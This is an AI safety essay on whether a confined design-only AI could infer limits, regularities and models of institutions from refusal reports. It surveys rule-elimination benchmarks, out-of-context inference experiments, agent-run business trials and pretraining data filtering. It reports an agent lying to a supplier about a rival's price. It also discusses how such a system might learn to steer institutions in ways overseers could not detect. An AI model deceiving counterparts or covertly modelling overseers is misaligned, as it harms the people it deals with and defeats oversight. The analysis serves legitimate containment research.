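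The same paper compares poor and rich feedback more directly. In a game like Twenty Questions, three prompting methods succeeded in 19% to 43% of cases when the feedback only refuted guesses, and in every case when it named the violated requirement.

The researchers used Mastermind, the code-breaking game, to control the number of candidates, H. They kept the code at three positions and added colours, which raised H from 9 to 60. The success rate of the version of TRACE that used only refutations fell from 100% to 74%, and the average number of candidates it tested rose from 9 to 51. With names, TRACE's success rate stayed at 99% or more, but the number of candidates it tested still rose from 4 to 18. So names helped a great deal, but the length of the list still mattered, although the formula K/p might suggest otherwise.

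A second set of games raised the number of hidden rules instead, with six colours and at most 15 candidates to test. With ten rules, players given only refutations never succeeded, while those given names always did. A large construction project must satisfy far more than ten rules, which suggests that a system receiving only verdicts would struggle to learn them all.

TRACE also handled bad reports better than methods that accepted them immediately. When the researchers replaced half of the extracted names with wrong ones, TRACE succeeded for 60% of users, against 8% for the best of those methods. Missing messages did less harm. When half of them were blank, the share of runs in which the user accepted at least one list fell only from 95% to 93%. But TRACE tested each candidate up to 15 times and received much the same message each time, so it could lose some without much harm, whereas an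 implementer may send only one report per project.

TRACE does not catch a rule that is too strict, such as a 9-metre gap between containers, because it tests a rule only by producing answers that obey it. The proof for the version that uses names avoids this case by assuming that every wrong candidate conflicts with the true rules, as a wrong decade does for a film. But institutional rules often set minimums and maximums, and a guess that is too strict does not conflict with these.

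### What language models manage in practice

*Talking with Oompa Loompas* (Swain, Krishnatray and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on something close to verdict-only feedback. Each model had to talk with a bot in an invented language. When the model's sentence was valid, the bot marked it with one word and continued the conversation. Otherwise, it replied with a fixed expression of confusion. Each model had ten trials of up to 100 responses.

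No model completed a conversation. On average, 1% of GPT-4o-mini's sentences were valid, compared with 6% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 34% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. In one transcript, Gemini tried the bot's words in dozens of orders, and later it found valid sentences by repeating what the bot had just said. A design-only AI could similarly copy an approved battery, which might get the next one built, but the AI would not learn which features mattered.

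The test was hard because the language had no general grammar, only a fixed list of 100 sentences. Its roughly 25 words could form more than 15,000 three-word strings. As with the list of inverters, a model learned almost nothing about the other strings when one was rejected. The results fairly represent blind search by small models from 2025, but they are a poor guide to how well current models find rules that have some structure.

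Current models are far better. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, in which a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Chollet (2026) reported in March that people could solve all the games and that leading AI systems scored below 1%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in December with a special test setup. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally needs about as many actions as a person. However, the games show the effect of every action, which gives a player much more information than being told only whether a design was accepted or rejected.

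Some of that progress came from better elimination. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 attempts by two earlier models and found cases where a model abandoned a correct hypothesis and others where it kept a wrong one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a simple improvement that let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compress it when it grew too long. Without a record of why it rejected a hypothesis, a system may have to rule it out again.

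*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which models write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything that has happened so far to eliminate wrong rules, and use it to plan. The system reached 99% on the public games without any change to the models. A design-only AI could do the same with permits by writing down a supposed rule and checking whether it reproduces every past verdict before anyone submits another design.

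It is still hard to work out a rule from reports that point to a fault without explaining it. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents puzzles in which a player draws a path across a grid under hidden rules. If the path breaks a rule, the game rejects it and highlights the offending cells, much as a reviewer might circle part of a drawing without comment. The best of 18 models, Fable-5, solved 24% of the levels in the private games. The models could not run code, so they could not use the method of Zeng and colleagues.

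Ning and colleagues also tested models that were told the rules instead of having to discover them. On the first five levels of a separate set of games, this raised Opus-5's score from 59.9 to 97.8, where 100 means roughly human efficiency. A much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved only from 8.0 to 10.1, because it struggled to use the rules even when it had them. An implementer who explains a refusal would therefore probably help a strong design system much more than a weak one.

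### Where institutions break the assumptions

The proofs assume that the rules stay fixed, but Britain raised its threshold for grid studies from 1 MW to 5 MW in most places in May 2025. An AI that had learned the old limit perfectly would already have ruled out 5 MW as the limit. Simple elimination never restores a rejected candidate, so the AI would keep designing 1 MW solar farms. Those would all pass, so it would get no refusals showing that the limit had changed. It could give old reports less weight or occasionally retest old limits, but either would require more verdicts. If rules changed faster than verdicts arrived, the AI might never learn the current ones.

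The proofs also assume that the true rule is on the list of candidates. In the earlier case of the narrow access road, the AI heard only about the spacing. If its candidates are all distances between containers, refusals over the road will make it rule out one distance after another, including the right one. Eventually no candidate may be left, which at least shows that the list is missing something.

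Feedback must also be unbiased. Xu and colleagues define this to mean that the true hypothesis fits the feedback at least as well as any other on average, so random mistakes are allowed. They checked ten games of Battleship by hand and found that the true hypothesis was among the model's candidates about 96% of the time. But a contractor who planned the road has a reason to hide information, which isn't a problem in Battleship. In the paper's analysis, a consistent error in judging feedback adds a loss to every round.

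Li and colleagues need a stricter condition, that feedback never contradicts a correct rule. If a reviewer misread a site plan and objected to containers that do stand 6 metres apart, the feedback would violate this condition, and TRACE would drop the correct rule after that one mistake. An AI that required a second refusal before dropping a rule would be safer but would learn more slowly.

Local exceptions break more than one of these assumptions. British areas with strained networks kept the 1 MW threshold, so a 3 MW solar farm could need a study in one town but not in another. No single limit fits both reports, so an AI that considers only single limits would have to reject one report as a mistake or be left with no candidates. It could explain both with a rule in which the limit depends on the state of the local network, but then it would be reasoning about why the grid operator has a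 limit as well as what the limit is.

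## Can a system get from separate rules to a picture of the institution?

A system could know about the town's grid operator at three levels. It may know a single limit, such as no more than 5 MW without a study. It may know a pattern in the limits, such as that they change from 5 MW to 1 MW at certain lines on the map. Or it may have a model of the operator itself, including who decides, in what order, with how much discretion, and what changes their decision.

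A system that knows a limit can predict the verdict on the next battery in the same town. If it knows a regularity, it can predict the limit in a town it has no reports from. With a model of the body, it can predict what will happen when something other than the design changes, such as the officer, the test results or the applicant's willingness to appeal. The argument for keeping an AI ignorant is strongest for models of the body, so it matters how much of such a model a system can build from implementers' reports.

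### What each step needs

The town's four reports provide limits and little else. The table gives examples of the further evidence that would take the AI beyond them.

| Report | Limit | Evidence for a regularity | Evidence for a model of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit denial | 6 metres between containers | Towns under the same fire authority all need 6 metres, while towns under its neighbour need 4 | The authority accepts 3 metres after it sees a fire test |
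| Vendor substitution | Not the original inverter | Builders use the same three models throughout the utility's area | A fourth model appears soon after its maker sends the utility test results |
| Failed procurement | A domestic transformer | Foreign parts cause trouble only in projects with this funding | The programme grants a waiver when no domestic factory can deliver |
| Regulatory objection | 5 MW without a study | The threshold is 5 MW on one side of a line and 1 MW on the other | An 8 MW battery passes the study where the network has spare capacity |

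To find a regularity, the AI mostly needs more reports of the same kind from more places. Suppose 40 towns lie along a road from north to south, and the AI knows that each has a threshold of either 1 MW or 5 MW. There are about 1.1 trillion ways to assign the two thresholds to the towns, but the threshold changes at most once along the road in only 80 of them. If each town had picked its threshold by tossing a coin, the chance of seeing at most one change would be about one in 14 billion. An AI that saw a single change could safely conclude that a line divides the 1 MW towns from the 5 MW towns, and could use that line to design a battery for a 41st town.

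The AI still would not know what the line divides. The line could be the border between two utilities or two counties, or a mountain range that splits the network. To tell these apart, the AI needs reports in which the design stays much the same and something around it changes, but implementers have little reason to produce such reports on purpose.

### Signs that a limit is not physical

Before a system can model an institution, it has to suspect that one exists. It might be able to do this from the numbers alone, because institutional limits tend to have three features that physical limits lack:

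1. They are round numbers. The fire authority wants 6 metres between containers, not 5.83.
2. They jump where physics is smooth. A battery of 5.01 MW strains a network almost exactly as much as one of 4.99 MW, but only the larger one needs a long study.
3. They differ between identical sites. Two towns with the same cables and transformers get different answers because they are on different sides of a line.

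This argument rests on reasoning, not measurements. A system with a poor grasp of physics gets many surprising reports, mostly because of its own errors. As its grasp improves, it gets fewer, and people come to cause most of them. The uncomfortable implication is that the training that makes a design-only AI useful would also make institutions easier for it to notice.

A rough calculation shows how strongly a round number suggests an institutional cause. Of the 1,024 possible limits listed earlier, only ten are whole numbers of megawatts. If a physical limit is equally likely to take any of these values, it will be a whole number about 1% of the time. Suppose half of institutional limits are whole numbers, and the AI initially thinks physical and institutional causes are equally likely. Once it learns that the limit is exactly 5 MW, it should be about 98% confident that the cause is institutional.

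But round numbers are common in engineering too. Manufacturers sell transformers in standard ratings, including 5 megavolt-amperes (MVA), or roughly 5 MW. Bolts, pipes, cables and shipping containers also come in standard sizes. If a third of engineering limits were whole numbers for reasons like these, the same calculation would give only 60%, and the AI would have learned very little from the roundness of the number.

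Jumps are no more reliable. A circuit breaker carries current up to its setting and then cuts it off. A column that holds one load may buckle under a slightly larger one. A good simulator would predict both, but only if the AI knew which breaker was on the site.

Even a difference between matching sites can have an engineering cause. Eastern Japan runs its electricity at 50 cycles a second and western Japan at 60. Although the split began with decisions about which foreign equipment to buy, generators and motors on each side turn at different speeds, so a machine that suits one town may fail in another nearby. An AI that knew the two towns only by their climate, soil and demand might mistake this for a difference between two permit offices.

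Japan's case also shows that the contrast between physics and institutions is not clear enough to support the argument. Nothing in physics requires a transformer to be rated at 5 MVA, and a factory could build one rated at 5.4. Standard sizes come from agreements among manufacturers and standards bodies, which are institutions too. So the three signs are better evidence of convention than of somebody with the power to refuse.

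An AI could separate the two by seeing what happens when a design departs from the number. A non-standard transformer usually costs more and takes longer to arrive, whereas a battery just above the operator's threshold triggers a new procedure.

Some institutional limits don't look like round numbers. The British fire chiefs' gap of 0.914 metres is 3 feet, but a system that works only in metres could mistake it for the output of a fire simulation. An AI that knew about feet would have a clue that the figure was a convention, and that it probably came from a country that measures in feet. The AI could then learn something about where one institution gets its rules from a single number.

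### Many institutions fit the same verdicts

Suppose the AI correctly concludes that an office is behind the 6-metre rule. The office could be one of several kinds, and three examples show the difficulty.

| Kind of office | 6 metres | 3 metres | 3 metres with a fire test | 3 metres, another officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies a fixed rule | Accepted | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Weighs the evidence | Accepted | Refused | Accepted | Refused |
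| Has one officer who likes 6 metres | Accepted | Refused | Refused | Accepted |

All three offices give the same answers to plain designs at 6 and 3 metres. Once the town has its permit at 6 metres, its implementers have no reason to go back and ask for 3, so the AI may never see the cases in which the offices differ. More approvals at 6 metres would not help it tell them apart. The remaining cases would distinguish these three offices, but not every possible office. For example, an office that copied its rule from an insurer would behave just like the first until the insurer changed its requirements.

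Ruling out candidate rules therefore works much better for learning about limits than for learning about institutions. If two offices always give the same verdict, their limits are the same for any purpose a designer has, but the offices are still different bodies, and that difference matters to anyone who wants to change the verdict.

One reviewer's habit can pass for a rule for the same reason. In a small town, the same officer may handle every application for ten years, so the AI couldn't tell from the records whether a pattern came from the officer's habits or the office's rules. It would find out when the officer retired, if the next one happened to accept a design that the AI had stopped proposing.

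A rule change makes an old picture of the institution wrong, but it can also be the best evidence of who is in charge. The British threshold for grid studies rose in most places after a single decision by the energy regulator. An AI that saw dozens of local networks adopt the same new number within a few months would have reason to suspect a central authority. If the number had spread from one network to the next over several years, imitation would be a better explanation. A system can learn this from the timing of a change but not from years of stable rules, and only if its reports are dated and it keeps the old ones.

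The last objection is that the AI may not form a picture of an institution. If it has no concept of an organisation, it could store a table of exceptions: 6 metres here, 5 MW there, model B in this area. With four reports, such a table is the shortest way to record the facts. It is also enough to get the next battery approved, and the task doesn't reward the AI for working out what institution is behind the rules.

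With hundreds of reports, a table gets long and it becomes worthwhile to find a shorter way to represent it. The AI might notice that reports fall into groups that share limits, and that a certain kind of test result makes refusals rarer in one group. It could then predict what would change an office's answer without knowing that the office contained people. This would be the kind of model needed to steer the institution, but an overseer who searched the system for concepts such as "official" or "authority" might find nothing.

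### What a system can and cannot guess

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) examined how much a system could infer if it started out knowing almost nothing. MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly something can be written down. He proposed using one AI to build the most compact system that could still learn, then controlling what information that system received.

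Such a system would have no vocabulary, and Drexler pointed out that it could not guess one, because pure reasoning gives no grounds for expecting Chinese over English or Klingon. He made the same point about other facts that depend on accidents of history, including most of the content of academic fields such as biology. The 6-metre figure is one such fact, and so is the existence of a fire authority that can refuse a permit. The AI can't work out either without data, however intelligent it is.

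Drexler was much less sure what a system could infer once it had some knowledge. He thought the limits would sometimes be clear, and that it need not always be difficult to train a narrow specialist, such as one that designs hypersonic aircraft, without giving it direct or implied knowledge of politics. But he wrote that how much a system could infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". He also noted that in some domains, the tasks themselves carry information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world.

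A town's battery is one of the difficult cases, because its reports are informal accounts written by people with jobs, budgets and deadlines. Developers could be fairly confident that a system with no such data had learned nothing about the local fire authority. After a few hundred reports, they could not be as confident about what it had learned.

### Language models and hidden structure

Experiments with language models give a partial idea of how far such inference goes. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is motivated by a problem close to the one these developers face. Even if a company removes every statement of a dangerous fact from a model's training data, the model might still piece the fact together from hints in separate documents.

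In their best-known test, the researchers replaced the names of five cities, including Paris, with codes such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained the existing model further) on about 5,000 examples per city. Each example gave the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away, and none gave the coded city's real name. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model which city each code stood for, without showing it the examples again or letting it reason in writing. It gave the right name 56% of the time on average.

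The model could also use what it had inferred. When the researchers asked what people commonly eat in a coded city and offered foods from neighbouring countries as alternatives, it assigned 57% probability to the right one. Its new training data never mentioned food. It had identified the city as Paris from the distances and answered using what it already knew about Paris.

That second step is the important one for a design-only AI. A system that had never heard of Paris might have placed City 50337 correctly on a map, but it couldn't have described the city's food. In the same way, an AI might infer from refusals that something in the town enforces a distance of 6 metres. If it already knows what fire authorities are like, it can add that they employ officers, read test reports and answer to somebody; otherwise it has to learn each of those facts from further reports.

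Another test bears on discretion. The researchers trained models on the results of coin flips and checked whether they could tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The researchers calculated that anyone would need at least 122 flips to tell the two apart with 90% confidence. The models' answers leaned the right way in 22 of 24 training runs with GPT-3.5 and in all eight with GPT-4, although their absolute accuracy was not high.

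The arithmetic for coins also applies to permit offices. If two offices approve 70% and 80% of similar applications, an AI would need over a hundred decisions to tell which is more lenient, and most towns will not build that many batteries.

The one test in which the models struggled was also the closest to inferring an institution. In the others, a label such as "City 50337" marked the thing to be identified. In this one, each document showed three inputs and outputs produced by one of two mathematical functions, and nothing named the functions or indicated that there were two. GPT-3.5 learned to produce suitable outputs almost perfectly, but it did poorly, although better than chance, when it had to pick the right pair of functions from a list of options.

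Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to show this ability where it mattered for safety, because real cases would require much more complex inferences. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models, and both are now long out of date. A current system could also keep its reports in view and reason about them at length, which the experiment did not allow.

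More recent tests let a model discover unstated rules by acting, and GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows how good the best models have become at this. But the rules of those games do not depend on who is on duty, and players cannot appeal against them. So the score is strong evidence that current models can find limits and regularities, but much weaker evidence that they can work out who is responsible for them.

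### Models that ran businesses

Trials in which a model runs a business are closer to the town's situation, because suppliers, customers and officials can refuse, bargain and change their minds. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, the AI developer Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, email contacts it believed were wholesalers, keep notes, chat with customers and set prices.

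Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but it did not reliably learn from its mistakes. One employee questioned why it gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The employee had pointed out the fault, given a reason and implied a remedy, so Claudius did not fail for lack of information.

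Phase two of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used newer models and added a second AI agent as chief executive, whose approval was required for financial decisions. This gave Claudius a small institution to deal with. The chief executive denied more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. With about eight in nine requests approved, Claudius had little need to study the reasons for the refusals.

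The clearest case of learning from an objection began when an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a US law from 1958, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. The chief executive cancelled the deal and promised to stick to "legal bulk sourcing assistance only".

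One sentence from someone who knew the law changed the decision, which fits the earlier finding that a named rule is far more useful than a refusal. The promise was broader than the rule, but a promise is poor evidence of understanding, as Claudius's discounts had shown. In another incident, Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and a colleague had to point out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

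The shop did improve, and Anthropic gives much of the credit to procedures. Its staff prompted Claudius to check prices and delivery times before it made an offer, and the company compared such procedures to "a kind of institutional memory". People had worked out the lesson from Claudius's failures and written it down, so Claudius only had to follow it.

Andon Labs, the company that helped set up the shop, also runs a simulated version called *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make money from a vending machine. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to change the terms of a deal. Deliveries arrive late, and trusted suppliers go out of business. The models that do best keep negotiating or find better suppliers, so a refusal or a failed order is useful to them mainly as a reason to go elsewhere.

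Current models cope well with such setbacks, judging by their scores. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance, at $15,515, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235.

Opus 5.5 also did more with a refusal than learn a limit from it. In one run, it was paying a supplier $1.35 per soda and asked for a price of $1.00, which the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00, and the competitor matched the false quote.

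To do this, Opus 5.5 needed some idea of what changes a supplier's answer, which is knowledge of the third and most sensitive kind. That knowledge almost certainly came from its general training, because it sent the email on the sixth day of the simulated year, too early to have learned from experience how suppliers respond to rival offers. It learned only the number from the refusal. High scores did not depend on deception, either, since Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied.

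Trials with real money have gone worse. All fifteen online businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* made a loss, including those run by Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. However, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the trial lasted just over three days. Many permit offices would not have started reviewing an application by then, so the result is little evidence of how well a system can learn from refusals.

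In April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. In its first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although there was no stove. According to Willison (2026), when staff said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona had treated the first objection as a problem with one appliance and looked for a way around it. A design-only AI could make the same mistake with a permit if it fixed the feature named in the report but missed the concern behind it.

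Mona also had trouble keeping what it learned. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an Andon Labs employee who explained that Mona forgot its past orders once they dropped out of its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. A system with this weakness could obey fifty corrections and still fail to learn the pattern in them. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days.

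These trials cannot settle what a confined system would learn, because every model in them had general training and already knew about shops, laws and officials. Each model could also act directly, by emailing a supplier or trying a new price, and see the result, whereas a design-only AI could experiment only through its designs and would have to wait for someone to implement them.

The café's application for an outdoor seating permit shows how Mona's knowledge differs from a design-only AI's. According to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*, Mona applied to the Swedish police with a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen. Mona knew that officials expect a drawing. A design-only AI would have accurate drawings of the site but wouldn't know that the police wanted one, which it could learn from a one-line refusal.

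## What does feedback add if the model has already read the rules?

The town's AI started with no institutional knowledge, unlike the models most people use. A leading language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, in a stage called pretraining, including building codes, statutes and procurement manuals. One objection to keeping a design-only AI ignorant is therefore that a model that has already read the rules would learn nothing new from a refused permit.

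For written rules, the objection is mostly right. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on Hong Kong's fire safety code without showing them its text. When the prompt named the code, the commercial models answered about 80% to 90% of 400 multiple-choice questions correctly. Grok-4 scored highest, at 90%, perhaps because it could search the web, but Gemini 3 came within a point. Some questions were easy to guess, such as one about an escape route through a locked room containing paper and solvents, which may have raised the scores. But the best current models are newer than those tested and would probably do better.

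Some design systems have never read a building code, and those that have can still learn a lot from a refusal.

### Design systems with and without institutional knowledge

Narrow generators and optimisers, which propose structures, proteins or chip layouts, know almost nothing about institutions because they never learned from ordinary text. In *OAT3D*, Chen, Thiamchaiboonthawee and colleagues (2026) trained a model of this kind to place material inside a rectangular block so that the resulting structure is as stiff as possible. Its inputs are the loads, the supports, the block's dimensions and the share of the block that material may fill. The paper reports each structure's "compliance", which in structural engineering means how far it gives under a load, not whether it obeys a rule.

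OAT3D learned from 501,865 structures that a conventional optimiser had produced for randomly generated problems. It proposes a structure in 1.2 seconds on average, while the optimiser takes 55 seconds on the same hardware. The speed-up falls from about 45 times to 3.65 times if the optimiser then refines the proposal to within 5% of its own result. Because the problems were random, no permit office reviewed the structures OAT3D learned from. A generator that learned from real, approved buildings could pick up some institutional knowledge, such as the habits of permit offices, from the buildings' shapes.

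OAT3D's training is close to what Hubinger proposed for STEM AI, but the model can't read a refusal letter. If an official objected to one of its structures, an engineer would have to turn the objection into new dimensions or loads. The model would receive only those numbers, so it wouldn't learn what the engineer had learned about the official.

Designers built on general language models can read the letter and bring a lot of institutional knowledge to it. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one called PE-Loop, which designs the structural frames of buildings. A language model proposes changes, such as adding a wall, and a physics engine calculates how the building would respond to gravity, wind and earthquakes. The design passes only if every result is within the limits of the relevant building code. The researchers compiled these limits from 86 codes in six families,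 including those of China, Europe and the United States.

The feedback in PE-Loop is therefore partly institutional, because the physics engine calculates how far a tower sways but the building code sets the limit. When the researchers had a language model judge the designs instead, 58% of the designs it accepted broke the code, so the model could not reliably apply whatever it had read about building codes.

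The codes also limit beam proportions. In the main tests, PE-Loop received no feedback on these limits, and only 35% to 46% of its designs met them, depending on which language model it used. This was partly because the model could choose only from a short list of changes. But such rules were probably in the models' pretraining data, and most of the designs still didn't meet them.

### What a refusal adds to a known rule

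Suppose an AI has read about Britain's two thresholds for grid studies, 5 MW and 1 MW, but doesn't know which applies in a particular town. It has two candidates to consider instead of 1,024, so a single report on whether a 3 MW solar farm there needed a study is enough to identify the right one. The AI that knew nothing about the threshold needed ten verdicts.

Once the well-read AI has identified the rule, it has the number and can also use everything else it has read about the rule, just as the model that identified Paris could then name the city's food. Pretraining makes each report more informative, so its implication for safety is the opposite of what the objection suggests.

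The Hong Kong test gives some idea of how much it helps to know which rules apply. When the prompt did not name the code, Grok-4's score fell from 90% to 84% and Claude Opus's from 86% to 81%, although a few models did equally well or slightly better. Implementers' reports often indicate incidentally which rules apply, because they name the office that refused.

Reports also show how an office interprets its rules. Qiu and colleagues asked 100 open-ended questions as well, but set 32 aside because experts disagreed too strongly about the models' answers. They note that even Hong Kong's Buildings Department may interpret the same provision differently. On the other 68 questions, experts gave the five models they rated average accuracy scores of 57 to 66 out of 100, where 60 is the score for an answer that leaves out critical information. Some raters marked answers down once they knew an AI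 had written them, so the scores may be a little low. Where experts disagree about what a provision requires, more reading may not help, but a decision on a real application shows what one office currently accepts.

Enforcement also changes. Training text that ended in 2024 would include the British fire chiefs' suggestion of 6 metres between battery containers but not the 2025 guidance that replaced it. A newer model might be trained on both and still be unable to determine which one a particular planner uses, or whether an office has stopped enforcing a rule. One recent refusal or approval could show what that office currently enforces.

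Prior reading can also lead an AI to the wrong explanation. If a town's grid operator objects to a 4 MW battery because of its own unpublished 3 MW limit, the AI may conclude from the rules it has read that the town is in an area with a 1 MW limit. It will then design batteries that are smaller than necessary, and no refusal will correct this overcautious mistake either.

### A store of approved rules

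Reading helps least with preferences that nobody has published. *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs for Adaptive Design Review* (Alnuzha and Bloch, 2026) reports that designers routinely apply company standards and rules of thumb that are rarely written down in a form that checking software can use. Their add-in for the building-design program Revit turns such rules into lasting institutional knowledge.

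A designer types a requirement in ordinary language. A language model then looks for a matching rule in a knowledge graph, a database that links each rule to the parts of a building it covers and, for official rules, to the regulation it comes from. If the model finds a match, the system runs the computer code stored with that rule. Otherwise, the model writes new code, the system runs it on the building, and the designer checks the results. If the designer approves them, the system stores the rule and its code for later projects.

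The first experiment used six stored rules from American and Israeli codes, such as the minimum size of a column and the minimum area of a protected room. The researchers wrote five differently worded requests for each rule, and the system found the right rule all 30 times. Its results also agreed with manual checks. For example, it correctly flagged 134 of a building's 182 windows as needing protection against falls.

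In the second experiment, the model had to write checks for four rules that were not in the store, with five attempts at each.

| New rule | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| The ratio of a beam's length to its depth is below 20 | 5 of 5 |
| Doors are at least 32 inches wide | 5 of 5 |
| Bathroom doors open outwards | 3 of 5 |
| Bathroom doors don't hit furniture or fixtures | 1 of 5 |

Fourteen of the 20 attempts succeeded. In one of the six failures, the model could not produce working code within three tries. In the other five, the code ran but gave wrong results, so only somebody who knew the building could have caught the error. Alnuzha and Bloch also ran each successful rule on a different building, without asking the language model to write anything new, and the results again matched manual checks.

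The town's implementers could use such a system to store the fire authority's demand for 6 metres between containers. But spatial rules like this one gave the model the most trouble, so an engineer would have to test the new check, perhaps by deliberately placing two containers too close together, as Alnuzha and Bloch suggest. After approval, the rule would apply to every later battery, even if the rule was mistaken or developers replaced the language model.

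The experiments show that a system can keep and reuse rules that people give it, but not that a store of rules built from refusals would stay accurate, because the requests came from researchers rather than permit offices and the tests didn't cover years of changing rules. The store also contains only limits and their sources, not how officials reach decisions, although a general language model that consults it may already know a lot about that.

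### Filtering the training data

If reading the rules makes reports more revealing, developers could try to remove the rules from the pretraining text. The most relevant experiments concern biology and medicine. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to see whether filtering the training text could keep them ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and were trained on 550 billion tokens of text.

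The strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which the researchers had compiled from papers on potentially dangerous biology with the help of a language model. It removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. The filtered models scored at chance on the harder of two tests of the hazardous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

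Two later studies used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. Accuracy on medical exam questions fell to around chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

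In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) both filtered out medical text and pushed the model away from it during pretraining. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone.

A design-only AI, however, would receive the missing information in its prompt, and filtering did much less when models were given information that way. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of a language model and gave their models the summary of a relevant biology paper with each one. The filtered models did well. The questions tested reading more than expertise, because the researchers had asked for ones that a non-expert could easily answer with the summary. But understanding a report that the fire authority wants 6 metres takes no more expertise than answering those questions.

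An AI would need more background to influence the fire authority, and a model without that background may struggle to learn it from a prompt. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used examples to try to teach modern programming to models trained on text from before 1931. The models solved only very simple problems, for instance by changing a plus sign to a minus sign in an example. So filtering might not stop an AI from using a limit in a report, but it could still make the AI worse at using a detailed account of how officials decide.

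O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, stopped models from using hazardous information in a prompt unless an attacker also trained the model further. But a design-only AI that could not process institutional information would be unable to act on its implementers' reports.

### Why institutions are harder to filter than biology

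Some of this applies to institutions. Building codes, procurement manuals and permit guides are distinctive, so a filter could find many of them. A model trained without them would probably lack the exact limits they set, just as the filtered models lacked the hazardous biology.

Knowledge of how institutions work is much more widespread. Novels, news reports and memoirs describe people who apply for things, get refused, complain and try again. Engineering textbooks refer to codes and inspectors. A simple blocklist would have trouble because words such as "code", "regulator" and "authority" have other meanings. Token filtering could help when a useful engineering document contains an institutional passage, but somebody would still have to decide which words reveal too much about institutions.

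*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of the text it was looking for. It removed over 8% of the data, but only 44% of what it removed was on the forbidden subject. If these figures are accurate, the subject made up about 3.6% of the data, and the filter wrongly removed nearly 5% of everything else. If, say, 30% of ordinary text says something about how institutions behave, a filter for that text with the same error rates would remove roughly a third of the data.

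The filter would also miss 2% of the institutional text. If 30% of a 500-billion-token training set were about institutions, the filter would leave about 3 billion of those tokens, ten times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attempts to restore hazardous knowledge. A filter that works well for a rare subject can therefore leave a lot of text behind when the subject is common. However, the 30% figure is only a guess, and text scattered through pretraining may not have the same effect as concentrated training later.

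Language models limited to text from before a certain date show how hard it is to enforce even a clear boundary. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents that seemed to come from after 1930, but an early version of their model still showed knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used a stricter cutoff and found very little leakage. By their strict measure, the worst of their models showed knowledge of 0.1% of later events. However, it showed knowledge of only 6.2% of the earlier events it should have covered, so the low figure partly reflects its weak knowledge of history. They traced one leak, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a series of volumes dated by its first issue, which came out before the cutoff.

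The training text also included British parliamentary debates and records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. A model trained on text up to 1913 would know nothing about battery spacing, but it could know a lot about how officials argue, delay and give way. That is the opposite of what a design-only AI should know, because knowledge of how officials behave is more sensitive than knowledge of battery spacing.

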